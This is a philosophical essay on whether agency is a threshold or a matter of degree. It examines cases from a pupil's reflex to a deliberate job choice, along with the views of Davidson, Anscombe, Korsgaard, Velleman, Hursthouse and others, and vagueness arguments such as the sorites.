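# Does agency come in degrees, or does it begin at a threshold?

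## The cases between a reflex and a decision, and what "degrees" can mean

Agency is the capacity to act, and an agent is a being or system that has this capacity. People constantly distinguish what someone does from what happens to them, without needing a theory. If a gust of wind knocks a woman over, her fall happens to her, but getting up again is an action. The philosopher Luca Ferrero, in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency*, points out that much else depends on this distinction. People expect a man who is chasing them to justify himself, and they hold him responsible if he can't. A dog that chases them may have a goal, but they don't ask it for a justification. When a ball flies at them, they duck without looking for a goal behind its movement.

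The word "agency" also has a looser sense, in which anything that causes a change in something else acts on it, as vinegar acts on milk. Philosophers who argue about agency almost always mean something narrower, and they disagree about how narrow. On the threshold view, agency begins at a definite point, and there is none below it. Some place that point at an intention, others at a reason or at control by the whole creature. On the single-scale view, agency is one quantity, which things have more or less of. On the profile view, it has several dimensions, and a system can be high on one and low on another. The dispute used to be mostly about animals, habits and absent-minded movements. AI systems have added much behaviour that looks neither reflexive nor considered.

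Seven cases cover most of the ground:

- A pupil narrows in bright light.
- A bacterium swims towards sugar.
- A spider walks across a floor.
- A woman reading a newspaper idly moves her tongue along her teeth and does not notice.
- A practised driver changes gear while talking to a passenger.
- A football supporter jumps for joy when her team scores.
- A graduate takes a job after a week of weighing three offers.

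Almost everyone agrees that the pupil's narrowing is a reflex and that the graduate's choice of a job is a decision. A reflex is a response that a stimulus sets off with little or no dependence on the creature's aims. The graduate deliberates, meaning that she weighs considerations before acting and the weighing affects what she does. The cases in between are disputed. Harry Frankfurt made the pupil and the spider stock examples in the philosophy of action, and Brian O'Shaughnessy did the same for idle movements of the tongue.

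The cases in the list may not lie along a line, although their order, roughly from simple to sophisticated, suggests that they do. The pupil belongs to a human being, the most capable agent known, yet its narrowing seems a worse candidate for an action than anything the bacterium does.

### The standard conception and the middle of the list

Twentieth-century philosophy of action mostly started from decisions, such as taking a job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry describes what it calls the standard conception of action, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. On this conception, intentional action is more basic than action, so anything that counts as an action does so through its link to something the agent does intentionally. Acting intentionally is also closely connected with acting for a reason, which means acting because of something the agent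 sees as counting in favour of the action.

An example shows how the first part applies to accidents. A woman turns on the light in her house and thereby alerts a burglar she doesn't know is there. She did not alert him intentionally, but alerting him is still something she did. On one version of the conception, turning on the light and alerting the burglar are the same event under two descriptions, and the event is an action because it was intentional under at least one of them. On another version, alerting the burglar is a separate action, which she generated by intentionally turning on the light. On both versions, people act unintentionally only by acting intentionally. Correspondingly, a being is an agent if and only if it can act intentionally, so the standard conception sets the threshold for agency at the capacity for intentional action.

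Many philosophers combine the conception with a causal theory, on which an event is an intentional action if desires, beliefs or intentions cause it in the right way. But the conception does not require the theory, and the middle cases raise problems for the conception with or without it.

The tongue is the clearest difficulty. If someone asks the reader why she is running her tongue along her teeth, she will probably answer that she hadn't noticed. There was a description under which the woman with the light switch intended what she did, but it is hard to find one for the reader's tongue movement. On the standard conception, then, the movement falls on the same side of the line as the pupil's. Yet she can stop it as soon as she notices it, which nobody can do with a pupil. O'Shaughnessy called such movements sub-intentional acts and counted them among the things people do.

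The driver's gear change is easier for the standard conception to explain, but it still raises a difficulty. Critics point to habits like this one, and to jazz improvisation and quick conversation, as cases where people respond skilfully to a situation without planning. They argue that it is clumsy to explain the gear change by giving the driver a separate mental representation for each small movement, and better to explain it by her dispositions and the features of the road. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the exchange, defenders answer that people can act on an intention without bringing it consciously to mind. They add that the body uses stored motor routines to carry out larger intentions, so the gear change is part of carrying out the driver's intention to get home. This seems right but incomplete. The intention to get home has to cover hundreds of movements to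 which the driver gives no thought, and the defenders' answer does not explain why it covers the gear change but not the drumming of her fingers on the wheel.

The supporter who jumps for joy does so intentionally, at least in a thin sense, because nobody pushed her and she would not disown the jump. But on the early form of the standard conception, an agent acts for a reason when a short piece of reasoning could support her action, with a goal and a belief about how to reach it as premises. It is hard to say what the supporter's goal would be, since she does not jump in order to bring something about. Still, Ferrero lists jumping in celebration alongside building a house as a plain example of doing something, and most people would agree. Some philosophers who reject the standard conception go further and hold that an agent can start an action for no reason and with no prior intention.

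Whether a spider can have intentions depends on what one counts as an intention, a belief or a desire. If these states require language, a spider has none of them. On a more generous view, people may attribute them to an animal whenever doing so best explains its behaviour. This view does not settle the question either, because drives sometimes explain the behaviour equally well, and a drive need not involve any representation of a goal.

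Barandiaran and colleagues, whose 2009 proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses, define an agent as a unified thing, distinguishable from its surroundings, that does something by itself in accord with a goal or norm. They think bacteria qualify. A bacterium's only goal is to continue existing, and it can have that goal without an inner picture of it. Barandiaran and colleagues also require an agent to maintain itself by metabolism, so artificial systems lack even this minimal agency.

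Defenders of the standard conception can accommodate most of this by claiming less. They can offer it as an account of one central kind of agency, the intentional kind, and allow that there are more basic kinds. They would then need an account of those kinds. Elisabeth Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, sees this as the weakness of the approach, because starting from intentional action makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler forms. They would also leave open whether a more basic kind of agency is a smaller amount of the same thing or a different thing that people happen to use the same word for.

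### Movements and beings

The seven cases raise the question of whether a movement is an action and the separate question of whether a being is an agent. In Ferrero's example, a man whose arm jerks in a spasm, or whose arm someone else grabs and moves, is not the agent of that movement. He is still an agent, since he has the capacity to act and merely isn't using it. "Agent" can therefore name a role in a particular event or a kind of being.

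The examples of the pupil, the tongue, the gear change, the jump and the job all involve people, and hardly anyone doubts that people are agents. The only question in those cases is whether the movement is an action. With the spider and the bacterium, it is also an open question whether the creature is an agent. An action is something an agent does, so if the bacterium is not an agent, its swimming is not an action, however purposeful it looks.

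So a conclusion about the tongue does not carry over to the bacterium. If O'Shaughnessy is right that people act without intending to, then a being with intentions can do some things that none of its intentions cover. A being with no intentions might still be unable to do anything, because the tongue's movement may count as something the reader does only because it is hers and she could notice it and stop. Nor does a conclusion about the bacterium settle the case of the tongue. Even if bacteria are agents, that alone does not make the idle tongue movement an action, since much of what happens in an agent, such as digestion, is not something the agent does.

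Degrees of agency can describe a being or a single movement, and some of the disagreement comes from confusing the two. A child may have less agency than an adult in the sense of having fewer or weaker capacities. A movement may also be only partly its owner's doing. Ferrero mentions people under the spell or authority of somebody else, who seem neither simply agents nor simply passive in what they do. He leaves open whether they are agents, passive, or a mix of both.

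Colin McGinn argues in *Degrees of Intention* that actions, at least, are all or nothing, while beliefs and desires vary in strength. One can want a beer badly or only a little, but there are no degrees of drinking a whole beer, or of banging a drum thirteen times. Intention, in his view, is hard to place because it arises from states that have degrees and leads to events that don't. He suggests that the concept may need to be split into one sort of intention that has more or less force and another that is either on or off at the moment of acting.

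His point about action is weaker than it looks. One of his examples of something that is all or nothing is reaching one's thirtieth birthday, which is not an action, so the all-or-nothing character he describes belongs to events in general. It does not help with the idle tongue, where everyone agrees that the movement took place and the dispute is over whether to count it as something the reader did. His point about intention is a bigger problem for the standard conception. If the capacity for intentional action is the threshold of agency, and if intentions fade gradually as the desires and beliefs behind them weaken, then the threshold may not be as sharp as it appeared.

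### Four claims under one phrase

Someone who says that agency comes in degrees may be making any of four claims:

- The comparative claim: one thing can have more agency than another.
- The borderline claim: there are cases in which it is unclear, even with all the facts known, whether something is an agent or an action.
- The continuity claim: no difference in kind separates the simplest agents from the most sophisticated.
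- The plural claim: there is more than one scale on which agents differ.

People often treat arguments for one of these claims as arguments for another. The differences between the claims are easiest to see in things other than agency.

For bank accounts, the comparative claim is true and the borderline claim is false. One account can be further in credit than another, by any amount. But no account is a borderline case of being in credit, because an account is in credit exactly when its balance is above zero, even if only by one cent.

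John Rawls's idea of a range property, from *A Theory of Justice* (1999), is useful for the opposite combination. Rawls wanted to explain how people could be owed equal justice because of a natural capacity, which he called the capacity for moral personality, when they have it to different extents. Being inside a circle is a range property. Some points inside the circle are nearer the centre than others, but all are equally inside it. Moral personality could work in the same way. A person with the minimum capacity has the full protection of justice, and a greater capacity brings no greater claim to it.

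If someone draws the circle on a blackboard with thick chalk, some points lie under the chalk, and it is unclear whether they are inside. The borderline claim is then true, but the comparative claim is still false, because the points well inside the line are all equally inside. Rawls granted that the minimum for moral personality is likely to be vague, but he warned against confusing this vagueness with the thesis that basic rights should vary with capacity. The same warning applies to agency. A sneeze or a child's laughter at a clown, which Ferrero offers as borderline cases, may be hard to classify, but that difficulty is no evidence that the graduate has more agency than the driver.

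The comparative claim can also be true when the continuity claim is false. Water gets colder by degrees, but at zero degrees Celsius it freezes, and ice differs in kind from liquid water. Similarly, a person might have more control over her movements than a spider, by some measure that applies to both, and also have something that the spider lacks entirely. Ferrero describes an additive and a transformative picture of such differences. On the additive picture, higher kinds of agency add powers to lower kinds, and the lower powers work as before. On the transformative picture, the new capacities change the old ones too, so a reasoning creature's eating and walking are not just an animal's eating and walking with reasoning added. The additive picture fits easily with an ascending order of agents, but the transformative picture raises a problem for the continuity claim, because the thing being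 compared has itself changed.

One can also accept the continuity claim and reject the comparative one. Someone might think that a bacterium and a graduate both meet a single condition for agency, as two points can both lie inside one circle. On this view, they don't differ as agents in kind or in amount.

The plural claim is only partly independent, because it implies that things can be compared along each of several scales. It doesn't imply that they can be compared overall. If one town is hotter and another more humid, there may be no answer to which has more weather. Having several scales is also compatible with a sharp line. An examining board, for example, can require forty marks in each of two papers to pass.

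The threshold view is therefore compatible with the comparative claim, as long as the differences in amount lie above the threshold, and with borderline cases, as long as there are also clear cases of no agency. An experiment showing that rats control their movements more flexibly than spiders would not count against it. The single-scale view requires the comparative claim, but it can also be true if some things have no agency at all, in which case it too has a threshold, at zero.

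### Tall, wet and full

Linguists classify words that come in degrees, and their classification helps to say what kind of word "agent" is. One thing can be taller, wetter or fuller than another, but the words differ in how much of the quantity a thing needs before it counts as "tall", "wet" or "full".

How tall someone must be to count as tall depends on who they are compared with. A tall six-year-old is shorter than a short basketball player. The standard for "wet" doesn't shift in this way. A table with some moisture on it is wet, and with more it is wetter. "Full" requires the maximum, so a glass is full only when it holds as much as it can. A partly wet table is therefore wet, while a partly full glass is not full. "Slightly wet" is good English, but "slightly tall" sounds odd, because "slightly" marks a small distance above the bottom of a scale and height has no such starting point.

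| Word | When it applies | What follows if "agent" works the same way |
|---|---|---|
| tall | The amount passes a standard that the context sets | The spider may be an agent in one conversation and not in another |
| wet | There is any amount above zero | The spider is an agent if it has any of what agency consists in, and people have more |
| full | The amount is at its maximum | Only beings with the complete set of capacities are agents |

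Philosophers' vocabulary suggests that "agent" works like "wet". Barandiaran and colleagues call bacteria minimal agents, meaning that they really are agents, as a slightly wet towel really is wet. Ferrero calls the human form "full-blooded agency", an adjective that would be redundant if only the human form counted as agency. If "agent" worked like "full", a minimal agent would not be an agent, just as a glass with a drop in it is not full.

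"Agent" may also work like "tall", whose standard varies with context. A four-year-old who empties a jug over the carpet is an agent when the question is who made the mess, but people hesitate when the question is whether she can consent to surgery. If the standard for agency varies in this way, it makes no sense to ask whether a spider is an agent without saying what the answer is for. But the comparison is strained, because people say "tall for a six-year-old" but not "an agent for a bacterium". The hesitation over surgery may also be about responsibility or competence, which are different concepts and require more than agency does.

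If "agent" works like "wet", so that any amount of the relevant property is enough, and that property is control over one's own behaviour, then a thermostat seems to qualify, since it keeps a room at a set temperature and corrects for disturbances. Most people balk at that. Ferrero notes that one might want to exclude physical systems that merely tend towards an equilibrium, though they can look as if they were pursuing it. One way to exclude them is to require some fixed amount of control above zero. Another is to require a different ingredient, such as a capacity to represent goals, and keep the rule that any amount of it is enough.

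Nikolas Kirby (2024), in *The Problem of Basic Equality*, distinguishes these options with two terms. A range property, in his usage, is the property of having an amount of some quantity within set limits, such as a length of more than ten metres. A bare property is the property of having any amount of the quantity at all, such as having a length. Someone has to choose the limits for a range property, but a bare property requires no such choice and corresponds closely to the linguists' "wet".

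The choice matters because whoever draws a line above zero has to defend it. Kirby, who lists agency among the properties that people have in varying degrees, takes from Richard Arneson the idea of a pressure of reason. If having some of a quantity matters, then having more of it should matter more, other things equal. A range property seems to relieve this pressure because everything in the range has it equally. But Kirby argues that grounding equality this way only shifts the problem, since we still need to explain why being within the range matters so much if position within it doesn't matter at all. A defender of a threshold for agency faces a similar problem. If flexible control is what makes something an agent, and control increases steadily from thermostat to graduate, the defender needs an argument for why one particular level should be decisive. The argument might be that a new ability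 appears at that level, as ice does at 0°C. But then the new ability would explain why the level matters, and having that ability may again be a matter of having any or none.

None of this settles what the quantity is. Two people can agree that "agent" behaves like "wet" and still disagree about whether a bacterium is an agent, because one thinks agency consists in self-maintaining regulation and the other thinks it consists in acting on intentions. Much of the dispute between the threshold view and its rivals is about what agency consists in.

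### The sorites and the hidden line

An old argument seems to show that no line is possible. The Greeks made it about a heap of sand from which someone removes one grain at a time. It also applies to the graduate. She is an agent on her thirtieth birthday. If she is an agent on a given day, she was one the day before, since no one becomes an agent overnight. Repeating this step a little over eleven thousand times leads to the conclusion that she was an agent on the day of her conception, when she was a single cell.

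Some who credit bacteria with agency may accept this conclusion. Everyone else will think it false and doubt the step from one day to the day before. That step is appealing because "agent" seems to be what Robert van Rooij, in *Vagueness and linguistics*, describes as a tolerant expression, one that is insensitive to small changes in the things it is applied to. Taking a day off someone's age seems too small a change to affect whether they are an agent.

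If "agent" works like "wet", the argument's appeal is deceptive. There was a first day on which the growing child had any of whatever agency consists in, and the step back from that day fails because she had none the day before. The change might be tiny, and nobody may be able to date it, but going from none to some is enough for a word like "wet" to apply. If "agent" works like "tall", or names a range property whose lower edge is somewhere above zero, there is no obvious day on which the step fails, and the argument keeps its force.

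If she is an agent at thirty and was not one as a single cell, ordinary logic nevertheless implies that there was a day on which she was an agent though she had not been one the day before. Many philosophers find this incredible and instead revise the logic or the notion of truth. Some hold that for a stretch of days "she is an agent" is neither true nor false. Others allow sentences to be true to a degree, so that in her first year it might be half true that she is an agent. This differs from the comparative claim, because a sentence can be half true of something even when the property doesn't come in amounts, as with a point under the chalk line.

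Timothy Williamson keeps standard logic and accepts the sharp boundary. On his epistemic view of vagueness, there is a last day on which she is not yet an agent, and a borderline case is one where people cannot know which side of the line it falls on. The position of the line depends on how a whole community uses the word, in ways too complicated for anybody to trace, and slightly different usage would have moved it slightly. Someone who correctly believes that day 700 falls just after the line could easily have been wrong, since a small, unnoticed shift in usage would have moved the line past day 700 without changing the belief. A belief that is true by that much luck is not knowledge, so day 700 is a borderline case. Days far from the line leave a margin for error, so people can know whether she is an agent on those days.

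The usual objection is that nothing in the way people talk could be precise enough to choose day 700 over day 701. Williamson can reply that usage may settle the matter even if nobody can see how. That reply is consistent, but it gives no independent reason to believe that a sharp line exists. His reason for believing in one is that every alternative gives up some part of standard logic or of the ordinary idea of truth.

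This gives the threshold view some limited help. Its defenders need not be able to say where agency begins in a growing child or in a series of ever simpler animals, and a critic who merely asks them to do so has not refuted them. But Williamson's argument applies to every vague word. It implies that there is also an exact number of grains at which a heap stops being one, and nobody thinks that number marks anything important about sand. Someone who believes that agency begins at a threshold needs the line to mark an important difference, such as an ability that only things on one side have. Although the sorites cannot rule out such an ability, the epistemic view does not identify one.

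## The view that acting requires an intention or a reason

A defender of a threshold must identify an ability that matters and that some things lack completely. Donald Davidson proposed the ability to do something intentionally. He set out the resulting test for action in his essay "Agency" (1971), largely through examples of spilled coffee.

### Spilled coffee

A man may spill his coffee because he empties the cup on purpose, knowing that it holds coffee, because he empties it on purpose, believing that it holds tea, or because someone jiggles his hand. He spills the coffee intentionally only in the first case, and in the third the spilling is not his action at all. In the second case he did not mean to spill coffee, yet spilling it was something he did. Davidson explains this in the same way as the case of the light switch and the burglar. The man meant to spill what was in the cup, and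 his doing so was the same event as his spilling the coffee. So on this view, a person is the agent of an event if and only if there is some description of what he did under which he did it intentionally.

The test also covers mistakes. Nobody can misread a sign intentionally, because misreading is failing to do what one is trying to do. But someone who misreads a sign is intentionally reading it, so the misreading is still his action. In another of Davidson's examples, a naval officer presses a button to ring for a cup of tea, and the button fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. The officer is the agent of the sinking because he pressed the button intentionally. If a wave had thrown him against the button, the ship would still have sunk, but he would not have been the agent.

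On Davidson's test, a person is the agent of an act if it is intentional under at least one description. Whether an act is intentional depends on how it is described. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain but does not intentionally kill Polonius, although they are the same man. He is the agent of the killing however it is described, because it is intentional under one description. Every movement either has such a description or doesn't, so Davidson's test always gives a yes or a no.

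Davidson also argued that a person does not do more just because more follows from what she does. Suppose a queen moves her hand, empties a vial of poison into the king's ear and so kills him. Once she has moved her hand, she has nothing left to do. Moving her hand and killing the king are therefore one action, which we can describe with or without its consequences. The killing has worse consequences than an idle wave, but it is no more of an action. Likewise, the graduate's choice of a job after a week of thought is no more of an action than her flicking on a light.

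Davidson's line is easier to defend than a line drawn partway up a scale, because it depends on having at least one intentional description, which Kirby calls a bare property. Nobody has to explain why a particular amount should be decisive. Davidson did not claim that every case is clear, and he suggested that dozing might be borderline.

Davidson had hoped to explain agency without mentioning intention, and he tried to do so using causation. If someone poisons a grapefruit and the victim dies, the poisoner is the agent of the death because something he did caused it. This explains why he is the agent of his action's effects, but not why the first movement of his hand was an action, since he did not bring that movement about by doing something else. Davidson also considered the proposal that the man himself, rather than any event, caused his hand to move, and he raised a dilemma for it.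 Suppose the man's causing the movement is a separate event. If that event is an action, the movement was not the first thing he did. If it is not an action, the theory explains doing by an obscure sort of causing that is not a doing. But if the causing is not a separate event, saying that he caused the movement adds nothing to saying that he did it.

At that point he stopped looking for an analysis that does not appeal to intention, so his case for the threshold rests partly on the failure of one rival analysis. He did not test the idea that an action is a movement under the agent's control while it is happening, which Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1978.

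### The question "Why?"

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) proposes finding out whether someone is doing something intentionally by asking her why she is doing it, where the question is a request for a reason for acting. She refuses the question in this sense if she says that she wasn't aware she was doing it, that it was involuntary, or that she only found out by watching herself. She also refuses it if she names a cause that wasn't a reason, as when someone in one of Anscombe's examples explains that he knocked a cup off a table because a face at the window made him jump.

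Anscombe compared answering "For no particular reason" when asked why you are doing something to answering "none" when asked how much money you have in your pocket. In both cases the question applies, and the answer is that there is none. So a man who doodles during a meeting, and knows he is doodling, does it intentionally even if he has no reason to give.

When someone acts for a reason, one answer to the question "Why?" often leads to another. Anscombe imagined a man moving his arm up and down to work a pump. He is pumping to fill the water supply of a house, filling it to poison the people inside, and poisoning them to bring down a government. Each answer redescribes the same activity in a wider setting. Elijah Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, points out that the person's own understanding limits how far this can go. The man hopes that a better world will follow, but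 he has no idea how it would come about, so bringing it about is not part of what he is doing. An answer also fails if it doesn't make sense of the action, as when someone says he is going upstairs to fetch a camera that he knows is in the basement.

According to Millgram, Anscombe also argued that people cannot say "no reason" about everything they do, or even about most of it. If she is right, a creature must often act for reasons to be the kind of creature to which the question applies, but any single action of such a creature may lack a reason. The doodler can therefore still count as acting, while anything that never acts for a reason is excluded.

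Anscombe and Davidson disagreed about what an intention is. For Davidson, beliefs and desires cause a movement and thereby make it intentional. Anscombe thought it a mistake to treat an intention as something added to a movement. A cook who chops vegetables on a soapy board may intend to make a salad but not to put soap in it, though he is doing both. Anscombe argued that if his intention were a separate item, it could be paired with any description at all, so his chopping might count as part of his commute. Millgram does not find this convincing as it stands, since a mental state that directs a movement must obviously fit that movement. The disagreement bears on whether agency comes in degrees. If an intention is a separate cause, one can ask how strong it was and how much it contributed. If it is the way the parts of an action fit together, that question makes less sense.

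Anscombe's test also excludes animals less readily than it first appears to. She noted that people naturally ask why a cat is crouching and creeping along, and answer that it is stalking a bird, although the cat cannot answer the question itself. A philosopher who wants to exclude the cat needs a further argument.

### From action to language

Davidson supplied one in "Rational Animals" (1982). The essay is about which creatures can think. Together with the test from "Agency", it makes language a condition of acting at all. The reasoning runs as follows:

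- To act intentionally is to do something that one's beliefs and desires explain by showing it to be reasonable, so a creature without beliefs does nothing intentionally.
- No creature can have a belief without having many others.
- To have beliefs at all, a creature must have the concept of a belief, which includes the idea that a belief can be false.
- Only a creature with language can have that concept.

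To support the claim that beliefs come in networks, Davidson borrowed a story from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat, which swerves and goes up a maple, and the dog stands barking under a nearby oak. We would naturally say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. But suppose the oak is the oldest tree nearby. Davidson could make no sense of asking whether the dog also thinks the cat climbed the oldest tree. He doubted that the dog could think of the oak as a tree, because that would take many general beliefs, such as that trees grow, need water and burn. Thoughts "come only as a matched set", he wrote. He allowed borderline cases, but held that the difference between having some thoughts and having none is dramatic, because having one thought requires having many others.

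Davidson used surprise to explain why having beliefs requires the concept of belief. Suppose a man believes that he has a coin in his pocket, turns the pocket out and finds nothing. To be surprised, he must notice that his belief was wrong, not just stop holding it, and noticing this involves a belief about a belief. A creature without the concept of belief could be startled but not surprised. Davidson thought that nothing could have a general stock of beliefs without being open to surprises of this sort.

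Davidson's step to language depends on an analogy. A person bolted to the ground can see which direction an object is in, but to find out how far away it is, he needs a sighting from a second position. Similarly, Davidson suggested, a creature gets the idea of how things really are, as opposed to how they seem to it, only by comparing its view with another creature's, and language makes the comparison possible. He admitted that he did not know how to show that there was no other way to get the idea.

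Many people successfully explain what dogs do by attributing beliefs and desires to them. Davidson argued that this doesn't show that dogs have beliefs and desires, because the same method works for a heat-seeking missile. An observer who knew no engineering might best explain the missile's behaviour by supposing that it wants to destroy an aeroplane, but he would be wrong. Davidson conceded that animals are much more like people than missiles are, and that we often have no better way to explain what they do.

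Adina Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, objects to the two links in the chain that involve the concept of belief. If having the concept means understanding that other people can hold false beliefs, which is how psychologists test for it, then the usual findings show that children acquire it at about four. Two-year-olds already say what they want and where they think the ball is, so they have beliefs without the concept, and belief does not require it. Some newer studies suggest that infants understand false beliefs before they can speak. If they are right, the concept does not require language.

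Davidson probably meant something weaker, a grasp of the difference between how things are and how one takes them to be. Roskies replies that infants seem to have this too, since they look longer when a toy that should be behind a screen is missing. She also has two objections to the comparison with taking sightings. Two creatures could compare their views of an object by acting on it together, without speech. And a creature that learns from another's viewpoint must already regard the other as part of a world outside itself, the idea that the comparison was supposed to provide.

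The evidence about infants is inconclusive, because Davidson could say that an infant who stares is startled rather than surprised. But he had offered surprise as a sign of thought that did not depend on speech. If no behaviour short of speech can count as surprise, the example no longer supports the link to language. The objections to the comparison don't depend on experiments, and Davidson had no ready answer to them. The dog under the oak doesn't support the link either, because it may show only that English sentences poorly describe what goes on in a dog. As Roskies points out, even if thoughts need some sort of inner code with definite contents, a creature could have the code without being able to talk.

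Without the last step of Davidson's argument, from thought to language, agency would still begin with intention, but the argument would not show how low that threshold is. A creature that has beliefs and desires but no language would be above it.

### Reason as an addition and as a transformation

Matthew Boyle defends a sharp difference between rational and other creatures that does not depend on whether dogs have beliefs. In "Additive Theories of Rationality", he criticizes additive theories, which treat reason as an extra ability to examine an animal's perceptions and desires and sometimes overrule them. Boyle thinks these theories leave two things unexplained. If hunger reaches a person's reason only as a brute push, it is unclear how it could give her a reason to eat, as opposed to making her eat. The theories also seem to split one person into two subjects, an animal that wants things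 and a thinker that supervises it.

Boyle prefers the transformative picture. He holds that a rational creature's wanting is itself different, because when she wants bread, it already appears to her as worth having, and she can ask whether it really is. If that is right, the graduate's agency differs from a spider's in kind, not just in degree.

Boyle's view can survive the fact that children become rational over years without any visible jump, since a difference in kind can arrive slowly, as ice forms on a pond overnight. Stephen Butterfill's *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (2001) presents a harder case. People who see the last bus about to leave and start to run have a purpose, and there are good reasons to run, but they may not be aware of any. They may have felt only dismay, without thinking that they might reach the stop in time or that the driver might see them and wait. Butterfill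 thinks that such runs differ in kind from actions done in awareness of reasons, and that infants, dogs and rats act purposively while showing no sign of reflecting on reasons. But if a person sometimes runs for a bus in much the way a rat runs for cover, then reason has not transformed all her actions. A follower of Boyle might answer that, unlike a rat, the runner can be made to stop and think by being asked why she is running. That is true, but it shows only what she could do next, not whether her running was already different.

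Boyle's claim does not exclude spiders from agency either. It draws a sharp line between two kinds of agents but leaves open where the lower kind begins.

Christine Korsgaard also places a threshold above the animals, and she combines it with degrees. In *Self-Constitution* (2009) she allows that animals act, guided by instinct in how they respond to things. A self-conscious creature is aware of its impulse as an impulse, so it has to decide whether to follow it. Only such a creature acts for reasons as such, because only it asks whether a consideration is a reason. Her view of who acts in this way is therefore a threshold view.

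Human action itself, however, comes in degrees for her. She argues that in acting, a person makes herself into a single author of what she does, and that some choices achieve this better than others. The better a choice unifies the person, the more fully it is an action. Someone driven by a craving still acts, but defectively, just as a house with a leaking roof is still a house but a poor one. So a person can meet the threshold for action and still act to a low degree, which Davidson's test does not allow.

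Korsgaard's degrees measure how well a person meets a standard, which may not be a measure of agency. A single-minded embezzler seems as much the author of her thefts as an honest clerk is of his accounts. Korsgaard would deny that the embezzler is truly unified, because an obsession holds her together, rather than a principle she could endorse whatever happened. Readers who do not already share Korsgaard's ethics will probably find that hard to accept. They can still accept the more modest point that a person can be more or less in command of what she does, and explain it without saying that the embezzler or the addict acts to a lesser degree.

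### Idle movements

Davidson held that when a person acts, she knows what she is doing under some description. This is a weak requirement. A man who presses hard to make ten carbon copies may not know whether he is succeeding, but he knows that he is trying. A woman who runs her tongue along her teeth while reading doesn't know even that she is trying. If asked why she is doing it, she says that she hadn't noticed, which is one of the ways Anscombe thought a person could refuse the question "Why?" Yet it seems wrong to say that the movement merely happened to her.

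Defenders of this view can deny that the tongue movement was an action. But they would then have to class it with pupil dilation and digestion, and this would not answer O'Shaughnessy's reason for putting such movements in a separate category, which is that people make them themselves.

Defenders of the view can also say that the reader had an intention after all, of a very undemanding sort. The same issue arises with quicker movements. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*, a set of lecture notes on how to mark off actions, presents Kent Bach's claim that people scratch itches and duck under flying objects too automatically for these actions to be intentional. One might reply that the person who ducks has a standing intention to protect herself. Michael Bratman, whom the notes quote, thought it unclear whether so general an intention could explain why catching a particular ball was intentional.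 For the tongue, it is hard to think of a plausible standing intention. Defenders can postulate an inner state that steers the tongue and call it an intention, but the reader knows nothing of this state, and defenders who accept unknown intentions give up Anscombe's way of telling when an intention is present. They must also explain why no such state steers the pupil of the eye.

David Velleman would class the tongue's movement as mere activity, which he places between mere happenings and action in the full sense. Activity comes from the person's own motives, but the person does not take charge of it. In a 1992 article he described a man who meets an old friend to settle a small quarrel and finds himself replying more and more sharply until they part in anger. Later the man realises that he had come with an unacknowledged resolve to end the friendship. His desires and beliefs caused the remarks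 and made sense of them, yet he may feel that it was his resentment speaking and not him. Velleman concluded, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that causation by beliefs and desires leaves out the agent. He thought the agent's contribution came from a desire to act in accordance with reasons, because this is the one motive that a person cannot disown while still asking what to do.

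Alfred Mele objects that a desire cannot play the part of an agent, because desires do not deliberate or decide as agents do. He also thinks that the angry man took part in the quarrel, though in a defective way. This seems the better description, since people would hold him responsible for his remarks even if he said that it was his resentment talking.

The middle category, activity, is more useful for the tongue, because the reader plausibly neither undergoes the movement nor takes charge of it. But if activity is something she does, then acting, in the broad sense opposed to what merely happens, begins below intention and reasons, and Velleman's upper line marks the start of a more impressive kind of action. If activity is not something she does, putting the movement in this category only names the difficulty.

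### Jumping for joy

In "Arational Actions" (1991), Rosalind Hursthouse argues that an action can be intentional without being done for a reason. Her examples include jumping for joy, ruffling someone's hair out of affection, and throwing a tin opener that won't work. In another, Jane tears at a photograph of Joan and gouges out the eyes in a fit of hatred. People do such things intentionally, but only because they are in the grip of an emotion. They are not trying to achieve anything, and none of their beliefs shows why the action was worth doing.

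The natural target is Davidson's earlier account in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), on which someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude to actions of a certain kind and believes that what she is doing is of that kind. It would be absurd to say that Jane wants to scratch out Joan's eyes and believes that the photograph is Joan. It is more sensible to say that she wants to scratch the photograph and believes that she is scratching it. Davidson allows for this, since he thought that when people say they did something for no reason, they usually mean that they had no further reason beyond wanting to do it.

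But a reason in this sense explains very little. Hursthouse was asking what Jane saw in scratching the photograph, and saying that she wanted to scratch it doesn't answer that. A defender of the reasons line therefore has to choose what counts as a reason. If wanting to do something is already a reason for doing it, then people do everything they do intentionally for a reason, and the reasons line is the same as the intention line. If a reason has to show some point in the action, then the jump for joy is intentional but done for no reason, and the reasons line is more demanding.

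There is also a case that reasons depend on intentions. In an example from *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*, Ayesha and Beatrice both run for a bus. Ayesha runs to reach the stop in time, and Beatrice runs so that the driver will see her and wait. Both want to catch the bus, and they might share every relevant belief. One of those beliefs is Ayesha's reason because it led her to form the intention on which she acts. If so, whoever acts for a reason acts with an intention, but the jump for joy shows that someone can act with an intention and without a reason.

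### Infants and animals

A one-year-old who crawls across a room to a biscuit seems to be doing something, and so does a dog that digs under a fence. Davidson's two essays, read strictly and together, imply that neither acts. Many philosophers think this refutes the view. Defenders can retreat to the claim that intentional action is only one central kind of agency, but then they no longer hold that agency begins at intention.

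One could instead keep reasons as the threshold for agency and lower what it takes to have one. Butterfill compares two accounts of what makes a consideration someone's reason, held by theorists called the Mentalist and the Teleologist. Suppose Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up, and she likes lilies. According to the Mentalist, her liking them is Ashwin's reason because he acts on the belief that she does. According to the Teleologist, it is his reason because actions like his achieve their purpose, in the normal way, only if the other person likes lilies. Butterfill argues that the two accounts describe different kinds of action, one done for reasons that the agent has in view and one that merely responds to how things are.

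The Teleologist's account suits animals well. A spider that runs towards a shaking thread is doing what normally achieves its purpose if there is prey in the web, whether or not it has any thought about prey. But functions are found throughout living things. A heart also has a function and normal conditions for performing it, and its beating is nobody's action. To count the spider's run as an action but not the heartbeat, one has to say that the purpose belongs to the spider as a whole and not to one of its organs, and then the distinction no longer depends on intentions or reasons.

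### The seven cases under the two tests

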